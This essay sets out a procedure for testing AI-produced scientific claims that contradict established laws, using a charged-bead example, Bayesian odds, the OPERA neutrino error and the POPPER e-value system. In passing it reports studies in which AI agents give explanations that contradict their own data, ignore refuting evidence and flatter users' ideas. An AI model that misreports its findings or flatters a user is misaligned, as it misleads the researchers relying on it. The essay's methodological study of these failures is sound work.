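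Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) is a harder case for the rule. Most of its evidence consisted of facts that naturalists already knew, about fossils, breeding, useless organs, and the species found on islands. Darwin's most famous prediction came three years later, when he saw an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 cm long, and inferred that some moth there must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists described the moth in 1903. A reader who applied the rule strictly in 1859 would not have accepted evolution then, and might have waited decades to do so. But there was already a reason to accept it, because a single theory explained many unrelated facts without a separate adjustment for each.

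### Young theories and the missing time limit

Lakatos thought scientists could keep a theory that lacked successful predictions, and he wanted them to shelter a new programme from established rivals for a while. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules lagged behind its rival for decades, until Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it around 1905 to explain the jittering of small particles in water.

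Another of his examples concerns a conservation law. When certain atomic nuclei decay, the electron that comes out usually carries less energy than the nucleus has lost. Some physicists, including Niels Bohr, were ready to give up the strict conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried away the rest. Enrico Fermi built a theory on this in 1933–34, but it conflicted with the best data then available, and Lakatos found no serious sign that it had progressed by 1936. Bohr still accepted it that year. Physicists finally detected the neutrino in 1956.

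Paul Feyerabend, a friend and persistent critic of Lakatos, replied that such standards are useless without a time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to start a long period of progress, and if scientists may always wait a little longer, the standards rule nothing out. He called them "verbal ornaments". Lakatos refused to set a limit. He answered that it can be rational to stay with a failing programme, provided one admits how badly it is doing, and that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. But Lakatos then came close to telling people what to do himself, saying that journals should reject papers from degenerating programmes and foundations should refuse to fund them.

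Feyerabend's objection has less force against the rule for AI outputs, because the rule is about what people may act on today. An output that breaks a domain law and has no successful prediction is unacceptable now but may become acceptable later, so no one has to decide when to give up on it. Researchers can keep exploring the idea in the meantime. In 1936, for example, physicists had good reason to look for neutrinos but little reason to build anything that relied on them.

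### When the claimant can fit almost anything

The examples of Darwin, Einstein and the urn suggest that accommodated evidence can count. Deborah Mayo explains why it sometimes does by distinguishing two ways a fit can be guaranteed. An average calculated from a class's test scores will fit those scores whatever they are, but a false average would not fit them, so the fit is excellent evidence that the average is correct. The fit is poor evidence when the method would have produced a claim that fits whether or not the claim is true.

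A powerful model may well be able to produce a persuasive theory for whatever results it is given. One way to check is to give it altered results, such as the real ones with the outcomes of two experiments swapped, and ask it to explain them. If the new theory is as neat and persuasive as the one it offered for the real results, then its success in explaining the real results is very weak evidence for the original theory.

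Checking a formula for adjustable constants helps less with an AI system than it did with Einstein, because the system could go through a million formulas, none with an adjustable constant, and present the one that gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein could not have tried that many, which is part of why his formula was impressive. Mayo discusses a study with the same problem. It compared many aspects of how parents raised infants, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs to compare, some were likely to turn up by chance, so the number of pairs the researchers tried mattered as much as the strength of the correlations they reported.

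A prediction about a result that does not yet exist avoids this problem, because the claim cannot have been fitted to that result. The prediction has to follow from the part of the claim that breaks the law. Otherwise, anyone could attach a safe, unrelated prediction to a false claim. Agreement with known facts can still help people decide which claims deserve an expensive test. If a model trained on everything printed before 1915 had produced Einstein's formula, the formula's agreement with Mercury's known orbit would have been a good reason to send telescopes to the eclipse of 1919, but not to accept the formula before the photographs came back.

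## How would the test be run on a single AI output?

In an invented example, researchers on a space station film small charged beads circling a fixed metal sphere of opposite charge, one bead at a time, in a vacuum. The orbits have radii of 10 to 12 cm and are so close to circular that nobody can see where a bead comes closest to the sphere. The researchers give the films to an AI system and ask how the attraction changes with the distance $r$. They expect it to fall as $r^{-2}$, but the system outputs $r^{-2.3}$.

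AI developers already set tasks like this. In *Gravity-Bench-v1*, Koblischke, Jang and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of stars, some with gravity that falls as $r^{-(2+\alpha)}$, and asked AI agents to find $\alpha$. They could mark the answers because they had chosen $\alpha$ themselves, whereas nobody knows the answer for the beads.

### Name the law and its regime

The researchers first write down the statement that the output contradicts: "The attraction between a charged sphere and a small charged bead falls as $r^{-2}$." This is an approximation, because the fundamental law behind it, Coulomb's law, applies to point charges, and a metal sphere acts like a point charge only while its charge is evenly spread. A bead that comes close enough, or carries enough charge, pulls some of the sphere's charge towards itself.

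An exponent of 2.3 contradicts the working rule, but not necessarily Coulomb's law. Anyone who skips this step could mistake the effect of placing a bead too close to the sphere for a violation of the law.

### Rule out ordinary error

If the attraction falls as $r^{-2}$, a bead at 12 cm takes 1.315 times as long to orbit as a bead at 10 cm. If it falls as $r^{-2.3}$, the outer bead takes 1.351 times as long. The claim therefore rests on a 2.8% difference, which could have an ordinary cause. A lens that makes a 12.2 cm orbit look like 12.0 cm would be enough, and so would an outer bead with about 5% less charge than the inner one. The researchers can check both in an afternoon by filming a ruler and swapping the beads.

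AI systems are prone to miss this kind of cause. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put twelve models in a simulated room of balls and boxes and let them experiment without telling them what to look for. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law of physics, and a fifteenth had ordinary physics. In the ordinary room, an AI judge rejected 36.1% of the models' reports, either for announcing an altered law that did not exist or for explaining ordinary physics without support. One model decided that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after the same push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

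Models also tend to stop collecting data early. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 100 actions to 500, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unresolved.

The error may be in the mathematics instead of the data. In the 1740s, Leonhard Euler, Alexis Clairaut and Jean le Rond d'Alembert each calculated how fast the farthest point of the Moon's orbit should move round the Earth, and Newton's law seemed to give only about half the observed speed. In November 1747 Clairaut proposed changing the law. A passage translated in *The first-order orbital equation* (2025) describes adding a second term that falls as $r^{-4}$, which would matter for the Moon but be too small to notice in the planets. D'Alembert kept the law, according to *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015), because it had explained other irregularities in the Moon's motion so well.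 In 1749 Clairaut found that he had left out smaller terms in the Sun's effect on the Moon. When he included them, Newton's law gave the right answer.

Three of the best mathematicians in Europe had agreed on the discrepancy, but all had used approximations that were too rough. Several AI systems that repeat one another's calculation could also agree because they share such an approximation.

### State the amendment

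If the claim survives, somebody has to state what would replace the law and where the replacement would apply. Electric forces in general cannot fall as $r^{-2.3}$, because far more precise experiments have already shown otherwise. The amendment has to be narrower: "In this apparatus, the attraction falls as $r^{-2.3}$ from 10 cm out to at least 44 cm." Without the upper limit, the system could respond to a failed test at other distances by limiting its claim to the distances in the films. Asaph Hall's altered law of gravity, by contrast, was meant to hold everywhere, and Berche and Medina (2024) note in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* that it spoiled the results for planets other than Mercury.

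The amendment is easy to see here because the output is itself a force law. Often an AI system produces a formula that fits the data, and nobody can tell at first which part of the accepted theory it contradicts. Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, built a program for this situation. It takes a list of accepted axioms and a formula that does not follow from them, and looks for the smallest addition that would make the formula follow. Every axiom and formula has to be a polynomial equation, meaning one built from variables and constants using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The program works in three steps:

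1. *Encode.* It puts the axioms and the formula together and considers all the values of the variables that satisfy every equation at once.
2. *Decompose.* It splits this set of solutions into pieces that cannot be split further, just as the solutions of $xy = 0$ split into those with $x = 0$ and those with $y = 0$. Each piece has its own defining equations.
3. *Reason.* It adds these equations to the axioms one at a time and checks whether the formula now follows.

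In one test the formula was Kepler's third law, which relates the time two bodies take to circle each other to their masses and the distance between them. Srivastava and colleagues removed the law of gravity from the five axioms needed to derive it. The solutions split into four pieces. Three described useless cases in which at least one body had no mass. Out of all the equations that defined the pieces, only one passed the final check:

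$$F_g (d_1 + d_2)^2 = G m_1 m_2.$$

This equation is the missing law of gravity, where $F_g$ is the gravitational force, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the bodies, $d_1 + d_2$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The program recovered nearly every axiom when the researchers removed them one at a time from nine sets. When they removed two or three at once, it succeeded in 37 of 100 attempts. These tests were easier than a real violation, because the formula always followed from a complete set of axioms that the researchers already had. If a law is wrong rather than missing, someone first has to choose which law to remove, because adding an axiom cannot repair a contradiction.

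The program can also return several candidate axioms. When the missing axiom was that frequency times period equals 1, it returned that equation, a version with −1, and a restatement of one of the forces. A person has to choose among them, and an axiom that would explain the formula may still be false.

The restriction to polynomials is less severe than it sounds for the beads. Suppose the system had reported only that the period $T$ grows as $r^{1.65}$. Raising both sides to the 20th power gives $T^{20} = c\,r^{33}$, which is a polynomial equation. A bead of mass $m$ in a circular orbit needs a force $F = 4\pi^2 m r / T^2$, and combining the two equations gives

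$$F^{10} r^{23} = \text{constant},$$

or $F \propto r^{-2.3}$. But the exponent has to be a known fraction. Nobody could ask the program to find an unknown exponent $p$, because $r^p$ is not a polynomial in $p$. It also cannot yet handle differential equations, and much of physics is written in those.

### Derive a consequence on which the old law and the amendment disagree

The attraction on a bead, per unit of mass, is $k/r^p$, where $p = 2$ in the old law and $p = 2.3$ in the amendment.

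A bead in a circular orbit moves at speed $2\pi r/T$, so its acceleration towards the centre is $4\pi^2 r/T^2$. The attraction has to supply this:

$$\frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2} = \frac{k}{r^p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{k}}\, r^{(p+1)/2}.$$

At four times the radius, the period is longer by a factor of $4^{(p+1)/2} = 2^{p+1}$. The factor is 8 under the old law and 9.85 under the amendment. Going further out therefore increases the difference between the two predictions from 2.8% to 23%.

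The other consequence concerns orbits that are slightly squashed. Let $h = r^2\,d\theta/dt$, where $\theta$ is the angle the bead has turned through. This quantity stays constant because the attraction always points at the centre, and the distance obeys

$$\frac{d^2 r}{dt^2} = \frac{h^2}{r^3} - \frac{k}{r^p}.$$

In a circular orbit of radius $R$ the two terms cancel, and the bead turns at a rate $\omega$, with $\omega^2 = h^2/R^4 = k/R^{p+1}$. Now let $r = R + x$, where $x$ is small. The first term changes by $-3\omega^2 x$. The attraction changes by $-p\,\omega^2 x$, and it enters with a minus sign, so

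$$\frac{d^2 x}{dt^2} = -(3-p)\,\omega^2 x.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The bead moves in and out at the rate $\omega\sqrt{3-p}$ while it goes round at the rate $\omega$. Between its nearest and farthest points it completes half an oscillation, and in that time it turns through

$$\frac{180^\circ}{\sqrt{3-p}}.$$

For $p = 2$ this is 180°, so the nearest point stays where it is. For $p = 2.3$ it is 215°, and the bead turns through 430° before it is nearest again. The nearest point therefore moves forward by about 70° on every orbit. (Newton used the same result to work out that an exponent of 2 + 4/243 would account for the Moon's advance of about 3° per orbit.)

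An advance of 70° looks like the ideal test, since the old law gives zero and anyone could see the difference on film. But at the original distance it would be a poor one. Suppose the bead really is disturbing the charge on the sphere. Ordinary physics then gives an extra attraction that falls roughly as $r^{-5}$. If that extra part is 11% as strong as the main attraction at 11 cm, it fits the films as well as the amendment does. The formula for the angle still holds, with $p$ as the local steepness of the force, and the three explanations give these results:

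| | Old law | Old law with disturbed charge | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period at 44 cm divided by period at 11 cm | 8 | 8.4 | 9.85 |
| Advance of the nearest point per orbit, at 11 cm | 0° | 68° | 70° |
| Advance of the nearest point per orbit, at 44 cm | 0° | 1° | 70° |

An experiment at 11 cm would seem to confirm the amendment even if the only problem was that the bead was too close to the sphere. The researchers should test at 44 cm, where the disturbance from the bead being close to the sphere has almost gone. A good prediction has to distinguish the amendment from the best ordinary explanation as well as from the simplest form of the old law.

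Yang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-6 Astra did this. A red ball and a blue ball swapped colours each time they collided. Either the balls were exchanging colours or each was changing its own from one colour to the other. Repeating the collision could not settle the question, because the result would be the same under both explanations. GPT-6 Astra then collided two red balls, which would both stay red if balls exchanged colours and both turn blue if each changed its own. Both stayed red, so the balls were exchanging colours.

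### Record the prediction and the pass mark

Before anyone builds the larger orbit, the researchers put the dated prediction on a public register. They also record what counts as success, because no measurement will be exactly 9.85. If the system's exponent is uncertain by 0.02 either way, the period ratio should lie between 9.7 and 10.0, and the advance at 44 cm between 64° and 77°. The claim passes only if both measurements fall within these ranges.

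The testers also record how many orbits to film, which runs they will discard and why, and how they will calculate the result. Stopping as soon as the numbers look good produces more false successes, unless the statistical method allows for it. They also check that the experiment is precise enough. A laboratory that can measure the period ratio to 1% can easily tell 8.4 from 9.85, but one with errors of 10% might not, and a pass would then be weak evidence.

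### Have someone else test it

A second laboratory runs the experiment with its own beads, sphere and camera, because reusing the first laboratory's lens might reproduce the same error. It measures the orbits with ordinary software instead of the AI system, and preferably the people measuring them do not know which number the system predicted.

The system should not judge the outcome either. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief because the evidence refuted it in only 26%.

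### Decide

The decision should follow from what the researchers wrote down:

- If the ratio is 9.8 and the nearest point advances by 71°, they accept $r^{-2.3}$ for this apparatus between 10 and 44 cm. They do not use it at 2 metres or for other forces, and they start looking for a reason.
- If the ratio is 8.4 and the advance is 1°, the amendment has failed. The working rule needs a narrower regime, one that excludes beads close to the sphere, and Coulomb's law is untouched.
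- If the ratio is 8.0 with no advance, the old law stands and something was wrong with the films or the analysis.
- If the ratio is 9.2, none of the three explanations is right. The system may well respond that the exponent must be 2.2, which gives exactly that ratio. But it would have fitted the new exponent to the new result, so it needs a new prediction at another distance.

The last case fails by the recorded pass mark. It is the case people will be most tempted to accept, because 9.2 is closer to 9.85 than to 8 and feels like a partial success.

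### When the result is right and the explanation is wrong

Suppose the amendment passes, and the AI system adds that the force is spreading through a space of 3.3 dimensions. The force would then spread over spheres whose area grows as $r^{2.3}$ instead of $r^2$. That explanation fits the exponent, but the bead experiment has not tested it. It is a claim about the *mechanism*, the reason a result holds, and it needs its own prediction. For example, light from a small lamp in the same chamber should also fade as $r^{-2.3}$. If it fades as $r^{-2}$, that would count against the explanation, even though the formula for the beads still works.

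A model that predicts accurately may still give poor explanations. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds with strange forces, asked eleven models to work out the laws, and scored their predictions and explanations. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied the problem more closely in a simulation of a particle detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons produce flashes of light as they pass, and an AI agent had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could reveal which kind of particle had passed. One good method is to measure the fraction of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) of the first. This fraction is higher for a muon, which travels in a straight line and sends the detector a sharp burst of light from one short stretch of its track. An electron creates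 a shower of other particles, whose light is more spread out in time.

Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, and varied what the agents were told. The table counts episodes in which an agent's result held up on the data it offered as evidence but its explanation contradicted its own data or claimed more than the data supported.

| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 |
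|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and a five-step procedure, including a step for challenging its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The good method and the reason it works | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two possible methods and a partly false account of the physics | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The three Claude agents in the first row all recognized that early light matters, but mistakenly defined "early" as the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. With the particle's path 10 metres from the detector, an average of 92% of an electron's photons and 69% of a muon's fell in that window, so the two looked easy to tell apart. The agents attributed the difference to a sharper initial burst from electrons, but it arose because electrons were producing about eight times as many photons. With so many photons, a few usually arrive very late, which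 stretches the event's duration and leaves most of the others in its first quarter. When Eulig counted the photons in the first nanosecond of the same events, the share was higher for muons (37%) than for electrons (17%). At 25 metres, where both particles leave only about four photons, the agents' method stopped working.

An agent that corrects someone else's mistake may still not check its own explanation. Another Claude agent was told, falsely, that electrons produce more early light. It checked this against its data and rejected it, as did the other four agents given the false account. It then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and explained that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its photons over 10–15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.5 for electrons.

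Eulig proposes a *regime-shift check* for such cases:

1. Find the agent's explanation of why its method works.
2. Turn it into a prediction about which quantity will be larger in a neighbouring regime, one the agent did not use when it proposed the method.
3. Look up the data for that regime, or run the simulation once more to get them.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the explanation before anyone accepts a claim based on it.

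This check flagged four of the seven faulty explanations. It missed the three agents with the stretched window, so Eulig used a second check that applied the good method to their data and showed that muons had more early light. Together the checks flagged all seven, but Eulig designed both after classifying the episodes, so this is weak evidence of how many they would catch in a new set. The second check also requires people to know the right method already, so only the regime-shift check would be available for a real discovery.

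The regime-shift check can also go wrong by chance. One of its four successes was against a Gemini agent that expected muons to have the wider spread and found the reverse at 25 metres. When Eulig combined many runs, muons did have the wider spread at that distance, so the contradiction was a fluke of one run, though the agent should still have taken it more seriously. The good method has the same weakness. At 25 metres, electrons had the wider spread in 11 of 26 single runs, so one extra simulation there would often have flagged a correct explanation. Step 3 needs enough data to give a reliable answer, and the amount should be set in advance, as with the beads.

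Eulig claims only that such errors exist. The study used one simulated task with few episodes of each kind, and a single person classified them. A wrong explanation can still pass the test if it happens to predict correctly in the regime someone chose to check.

### Advice for people with a breakthrough

A simpler version of the procedure already exists for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot. In the LessWrong forum post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax (2025) warns that many more people have been fooled this way than have made a real discovery, and recommends three steps.

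The first step is to show the idea to a different model, from a new account with no memory of earlier conversations, and to decide beforehand how much weight to give its answer. The suggested prompt does not mention whose idea it is, because models tend to flatter an author. People should not take the criticism back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away. This filter takes little effort, but it is not an independent check, because the two chatbots may have learned the same errors from the same texts.

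The second step is close to the procedure above. The researcher states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, finds a prediction that other theories do not make, registers it with the planned analysis, and runs the experiment. If the experiment would be too expensive, the researcher narrows the hypothesis until an affordable experiment can test it. The third step, taken only after the experiment, is to publish a short version with the data and ask for comments.

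In the comments, Charlie Steiner disagreed that an idea needs all these steps to "qualify as science". Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, fit formulas to data, and find simpler ways to get the predictions of an existing theory. One person may also propose an experiment and leave others to run it. Steiner still thought the steps were useful, because they let an outsider convince sceptical scientists without asking those scientists to do much work. Eggsyntax agreed with most of this, but feared that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception and decide that their own idea did not need testing.

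Steiner's point about science is right, and it is compatible with the rule for AI outputs. A simpler derivation of the same predictions breaks no law, so the test never applies to it. Under the rule, it is also preferable for someone other than the claimant to run the experiment, so an AI system may report $r^{-2.3}$ and leave testing at the larger orbit to others.

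## How much evidence should it take to overrule a law?

Under Bayes's rule, how much a passed test should change people's confidence in a law depends on how much they trusted the law beforehand. If the beads at 44 cm take 9.8 times as long to orbit as the beads at 11 cm, people can reasonably give up a working rule about one apparatus. But if an equally clean result contradicted the conservation of energy, most physicists would keep looking for a mistake.

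### Starting odds and passed tests

Let $C$ be the claim that the law fails in this case, $L$ the alternative that it holds, and $D$ the results of the tests. In its odds form, Bayes's rule is

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(L \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid L)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(L)}.$$

The last fraction is the *prior odds*, the odds before anyone ran the tests. The fraction before it is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the results are if the claim is true than if it is false.

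Suppose the prior odds that the law fails here are 1 to 10,000, and that a true claim always passes a test while a false one passes by luck 5% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05 = 20. One pass raises the odds to 1 to 500. Three passes multiply the prior odds by 8,000, which brings them to 0.8 to 1, so the law is still slightly more likely to hold than not. A fourth pass raises the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94% that the law fails.

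Most real tests are less reliable, because a true claim can fail them. If a true claim would pass 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. A failure divides those odds by nearly 5 but doesn't rule the claim out.

### When one fault can pass every test

Multiplying by 20 each time assumes that a false claim needs a fresh piece of luck for every test. But suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault somewhere, in a lens or a clock or a piece of software, that would make a false claim pass all of them. The probability that a false claim passes $n$ tests is then

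$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05^n.$$

This never falls below 0.01, so the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 100, and the odds can never exceed 1 to 100.

| Tests passed | Odds if the tests are independent | Odds with a 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 500 | 1 to 595 |
| 2 | 1 to 25 | 1 to 125 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1 | 1 to 101 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| 10 | About a billion to 1 | 1 to 100 |

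After the second test, more tests of the same kind in the same laboratory add almost no evidence, so independence matters more than the number of tests. Six tests in one laboratory leave the odds at 1 to 100. If three laboratories run two tests each, and each has its own separate 1% chance of a fault, each laboratory's results have a likelihood ratio of about 80. The three ratios multiply to 515,000, which brings the odds to about 50 to 1.

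Asking an AI system the same question again is an especially weak way to confirm its answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) describes a problem about an exploding projectile that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol attempted four times. Each time, the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points, although the fragments could land at different times. Because all four attempts made the same mistake, agreement between their answers would not have been evidence that they were correct.

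### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos travelled about 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector under Gran Sasso in Italy. Light would cover that distance in 2.44 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner. The effect was about 6 standard deviations (6σ) in size, meaning that random variation alone would produce one so large about once in a billion tries.

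The statistical method was one possible source of error. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, so nobody could tell which proton had led to which neutrino. The team had to compare the shape of the whole pulse with the arrival times of thousands of neutrinos. In late 2011 they repeated the measurement with very short bunches of protons, which let them time single neutrinos, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. This was a good test of the statistics, but it used the same clock, so it could not rule out a fault in the clock.

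That winter the team found two errors in their timing system, which they describe in the corrected version of their paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), by Adam, Agafonova and colleagues. A poorly connected optical cable let too little light reach the detector's master clock, which delayed the time signal by 73 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos' journey look shorter by the same amount. The clock also ran slightly fast, which partly offset the first error. With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty (from the equipment and method) of about 8, so the result is consistent with the speed of light.

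Data from LVD, another detector about 160 metres away with its own timing, showed when OPERA's timing error began. Muons, which are particles produced by cosmic rays, sometimes cross OPERA horizontally and then hit LVD. The difference between the two recorded times jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the team reconnected the cable. All 15,223 neutrinos in the analysis came from the period in between, so collecting more of them reduced the statistical uncertainty but not the error from the cable.

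Other measurements then settled the matter. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed neutrinos from the same beam with a separate detector at Gran Sasso and found no difference from the speed of light. Their check did not rely on OPERA's master clock, though a timing error at CERN could have affected both experiments. The OPERA team also found no difference when they measured again in 2012 with the cable fixed.

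The figure of one in a billion was only the probability of getting such a result by chance, and it did not account for faults in the experiment. Anyone who allowed even a 1% chance of an unnoticed fault should have capped the likelihood ratio at 100. Physicists also had strong reasons to assign low prior odds to faster-than-light neutrinos. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, whereas OPERA's excess was about 25 parts in a million. The supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so an effect that grew steeply with energy could have escaped notice, but that was an extra assumption that would have needed its own test.

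### Higher thresholds for stranger claims

Particle physicists usually require 5σ before they claim a discovery, which means random variation would produce so strong an effect with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes this threshold as a convention based on experience, not derived from first principles. Physicists look through so many charts that flukes are common. A 4σ fluke has a probability of about 1 in 32,000 in any one place, but by one estimate the field should expect several a year.

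In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), Lyons argues against using the same threshold for everything. The likelihood ratio has to overcome the prior odds, and these differ enormously between a particle that the standard theory predicts and a particle that breaks the speed limit. Lyons suggested a graded list, meant to provoke discussion more than to serve as a rulebook. It includes these searches:

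| Search | Would a discovery be surprising? | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No, the standard theory predicts them | 3σ |
| Higgs boson | Moderately | 5σ |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | 7σ |
| Gravitational waves | No | 7σ |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormously | More than 8σ |

The threshold for claiming a gravitational wave detection is high, even though the waves were widely expected to exist. A signal could arrive at any time and in many forms, so there are many chances for noise to resemble one. An AI system that has searched thousands of possible violations and reports the best one also needs a high threshold, for the same reason.

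OPERA's 6σ would have fallen short of Lyons's threshold for faster-than-light neutrinos, but that was partly luck. If the team's other uncertainties had been half as large, the same loose cable would have produced 12σ. No threshold protects against a fault that nobody included in the estimate, but a high one does protect against random flukes and errors somewhat larger than estimated. Lyons calculates that if an experiment's main uncertainty is systematic and the true value is twice the estimate, a 5σ result is really 2.5σ, and the probability of a fluke is 20,000 times greater.

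Lyons also reports a more useful suggestion from the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to calculate how large the unknown error would have to be to bring the result down to the threshold, and then judge whether an error of that size is plausible. In OPERA's case, an error of 60 nanoseconds would have removed the whole effect. An unnoticed error of that size was plausible, because a single optical fibre in the timing system delayed the signal by about 41,000 nanoseconds.

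Another weakness of a threshold in σ is that it measures only how badly the law fits. In Lyons's example, the law predicts 1 event, the new claim predicts 10, and the experimenters count 10. That result is 5.2σ against the law and about 1.2 million times more probable under the claim. They then run the experiment for ten times as long, so the law predicts 10 events and the claim predicts 100, and they count 31. This result is 5.3σ against the law, but about 120 million times more probable under the law than under the claim. Neither explanation fits, as with a ratio of 9.2 for the beads. A supervisor who looked only at σ would accept the claim even though it fits far worse than the law.

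### POPPER and e-values

Laboratories often have to combine several weak tests of one claim without knowing in advance how many they will run. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents built for this, called POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper. A user gives it a hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal). One agent predicts something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true and designs a test for it. A language model checks that the test is relevant, and another agent then writes and runs the analysis. The result is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.

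POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no real effect. It is like the payout on a one-euro bet against chance. If only chance is at work, nobody can expect to make money on such bets, so someone who has turned one euro into thirty has some evidence that something else is going on. The conversion is

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

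When there is no effect, a well-behaved p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the expected payout is

$$\int_0^1 \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}\, dp = 1.$$

POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests, as if the gambler staked all the winnings each time. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Unlike with ordinary p-values, the agents can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches $1/\alpha$, or continue after a disappointing result, and still keep the false positive rate at or below $\alpha$.

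The ZAP70 example ran for four rounds. Round 1 had a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. Because a p-value of 1 gives $e = \kappa$, $\kappa$ was 0.5, and the formula becomes $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$.

| Round | What the agents tested | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as that pathway's genes | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
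| 3 | Whether variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's | None, the test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Whether rare variants of ZAP70 go with differences in immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

The published total of 30.78 agrees, apart from rounding, if the failed third round counts as 0.5. Leaving that round out would give about 61. Either total would have passed, since Huang and colleagues had set $\alpha$ at 0.1 and needed only 10. Counting failures as 0.5 is still safer, because an agent that could drop a round without penalty might drop the ones that were going badly.

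### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on false positives depends on three assumptions:

1. *Implication.* If the main hypothesis is false, there is no real effect in any of the tests. A test that can succeed for some other reason breaks this assumption.
2. *Sequential information.* Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given everything the agents saw before that test, and the agents' training did not depend on the data.
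3. *Optional stopping.* The decision to stop depends only on the data seen so far.

The first condition is the hardest to satisfy when a claim contradicts a law. The bead test at 11 cm would fail this condition, because disturbed charge on the sphere could produce a large e-value even if the amendment were false. The hypothesis of "no real effect" therefore has to include the best ordinary explanation.

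Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on false hypotheses, which they made by shuffling the columns of real datasets to destroy any relationship between them. POPPER wrongly validated between 8% and 10% of these, close to the intended limit of 10%, and correctly validated 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. Without the relevance check, it wrongly validated between 13% and 34%. When a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran the whole system, the error rate reached 78% on one set of hypotheses. The mathematics was the same in every case, but the agents were worse at judging what followed from a hypothesis and at producing valid p-values.

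The second assumption is doubtful for a different reason. POPPER's design agent is given only the names and descriptions of the data tables, so it cannot choose a test by looking at the data. But the biological databases are public, and the language model was probably trained on papers based on them. It may therefore choose tests that those papers already show will succeed. Trials on shuffled data cannot measure this effect, because no paper describes relationships that exist only in a shuffled table.

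Even if all three assumptions hold, a 5% error rate is much too lax for a well-tested law. Suppose POPPER checks 10,001 outputs that break such a law, and only one of them is right. At 5%, it could validate 500 false outputs along with the true one. For a validated output to have even odds of being right, $\alpha$ has to be about 1 in 10,000, and the e-values have to multiply to 10,000. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a single test would need a p-value of $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$, close to 6σ. Three tests as strong as the last ZAP70 round would also be enough, since 23.1³ is about 12,000, provided that no single fault could have produced all three results.

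### Later criticism

No independent group seems to have re-measured POPPER's error rates. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, praise it for using agents to try to refute claims. They object that it has only reanalysed existing databases, although the method could in principle handle new physical experiments.

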